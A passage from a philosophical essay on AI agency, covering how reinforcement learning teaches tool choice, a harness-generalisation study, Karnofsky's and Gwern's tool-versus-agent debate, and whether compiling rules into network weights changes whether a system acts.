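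Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task in which `read_file` reports that `notes.txt` is missing. In four attempts it calls `read_file` again, and all four fail. In the other four it calls `search`, and three succeed. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.375. Each success is then 0.625 above average and each failure 0.375 below. A common training method uses these differences, after some rescaling, to raise or lower the probability of the tokens the model wrote. For `search`, they add up to

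$$3 \times 0.625 - 1 \times 0.375 = 1.5$$

and for the repeated `read_file` to −1.5. After many such tasks, the model searches when a file is missing, although no programmer wrote a rule telling it to.

Training also affects when a network stops. If attempts that stop before checking the result tend to fail, training makes the network less likely to stop at that point. The harness can still limit the number of steps or refuse to run a tool.

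What a model learns may suit only the harness it trained in. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: the instructions, the tool interface, the feedback from the environment, the handling of past messages and the workflow. Three versions of each part give $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. They trained models with reinforcement learning either in one harness or across 18, then tested them in harnesses not used in training, including Claude Code.

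On a set of professional tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 6.8% in Claude Code before this training. It completed 5.8% after training in a single harness and 14.8% after training in 18. Averaged over all the tests, the three scores were 21.9%, 29.8% and 39.0%. Training in one harness usually helped in others too, but the drop on the professional tasks shows that it can also teach habits that don't transfer. A model that has learned to choose tools, recover from errors and stop in many harnesses depends less on the details of any one of them. Training therefore partly determines whether fixed code or the weights make these choices.

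### Tools that become agents

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the answer to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating from acting and leave out the acting. The objection to network agency also depends on this separation, because on that view the network calculates and the code acts.

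The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the separation would not last, partly for economic reasons. If waiting for a person's approval takes half the time of a process, even infinitely fast software can only make the process twice as fast, so businesses will be tempted to remove the person.

Gwern's other reason is that a network can calculate better answers if it learns which parts of the input to examine, how long to compute, what data to collect and when to consult a database or other software. These are choices of action, so engineers who want the best possible tool will train it to choose actions, even if it only reports answers to a person.

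Current practice supports much of this. Language models now learn through reward when to search, open files and run programs, even for tasks where the user only wants an answer. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every request it sends them. If they are typical, people also check less than Karnofsky's proposal would require.

But control has not moved entirely from the program to the model. Qi and colleagues got good results by moving it back, and engineers still build fixed workflows. Gwern argued that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool because it can learn not to act when acting doesn't help, but acknowledged that this assumes enough data to learn from. Bai and colleagues' model got slightly worse after training in one harness, which shows why that assumption matters.

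Gwern's list of actions is also too broad to serve as an account of agency, because it includes the attention mechanism inside a network. If attention counted as action, an image classifier that used it would act whenever it labelled a photograph. But Gwern is right that calculating an answer can involve acting along the way, so we can't assume that a system acts only when it carries out its final answer.

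### Turning code into weights

Someone might still insist that a network can't act as long as hand-written code selects among its outputs. An engineer could then put the selection rule into the network. Let $r$ be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which many networks already use. The cat flap's rule, to open when the probability of a cat is above 0.9, becomes

$$\text{open} = r(1000p - 900) - r(1000p - 901)$$

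For a probability of 0.94, this gives 40 − 39 = 1, and the flap opens. For 0.88, it gives 0 − 0 = 0, and the flap stays shut. (Between 0.900 and 0.901 it gives a fraction, but larger weights can make that gap as narrow as we like.) The larger of two numbers is similarly

$$\max(a, b) = b + r(a - b)$$

so a network can also compare the values of moves. A loop requires a recurrent network, whose state after one step becomes part of the input to the next.

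Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can, given exact arithmetic and enough time. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, researchers at DeepMind built Tracr, a compiler that turns programs in a small specialised language into weights that carry them out. A programmer could also translate a trained network into ordinary code by writing out every multiplication and addition in it.

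Engineers could move the cat flap's rule from code into a network's weights without changing anything the flap does. If the flap counted as acting only after the move, agency would depend on how engineers store a rule. That is very hard to believe, so whether a rule is in code or weights can't by itself settle whether the system acts.

A defender of the objection can reply that a compiled rule is still not learned. A programmer chose the number 0.9, and putting it into a network doesn't change that. This reply is right if Dretske, Räz or Butlin is right about learning. But it gives up the original objection, because the important difference is now between learned and designed rules rather than between networks and code. A learned rule would likewise remain learned if someone translated it into ordinary code. The reply won't persuade Dennett, who cares about how the system behaves, not where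 its rules came from.

Some rules would be hard to classify. An engineer could compile a retry rule into a network and then train the whole network by reward. If training left the rule alone because it worked well, the rule would be partly designed and partly preserved by learning.

### What no network starts

None of these networks starts its own computation. Code ran the Sokoban network three times for every move, and the experimenters decided when it would get extra time. Compiling a loop into the weights doesn't change this, since something still has to advance the network from one step to the next. A language model can use a tool to schedule its own next run, but a timer then starts that run, and someone else started the first one.

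People don't start their own brains either, and someone woken by an alarm clock can still get up and act. But a living brain keeps going, while a network stops after each run until something calls it again. This is a good reason to include the loop that calls the network in any candidate for the agent, especially if acting requires guiding what happens over time. It doesn't follow that the loop makes the decisions, because the same loop could call a network that plans a route for each box or one with random weights.
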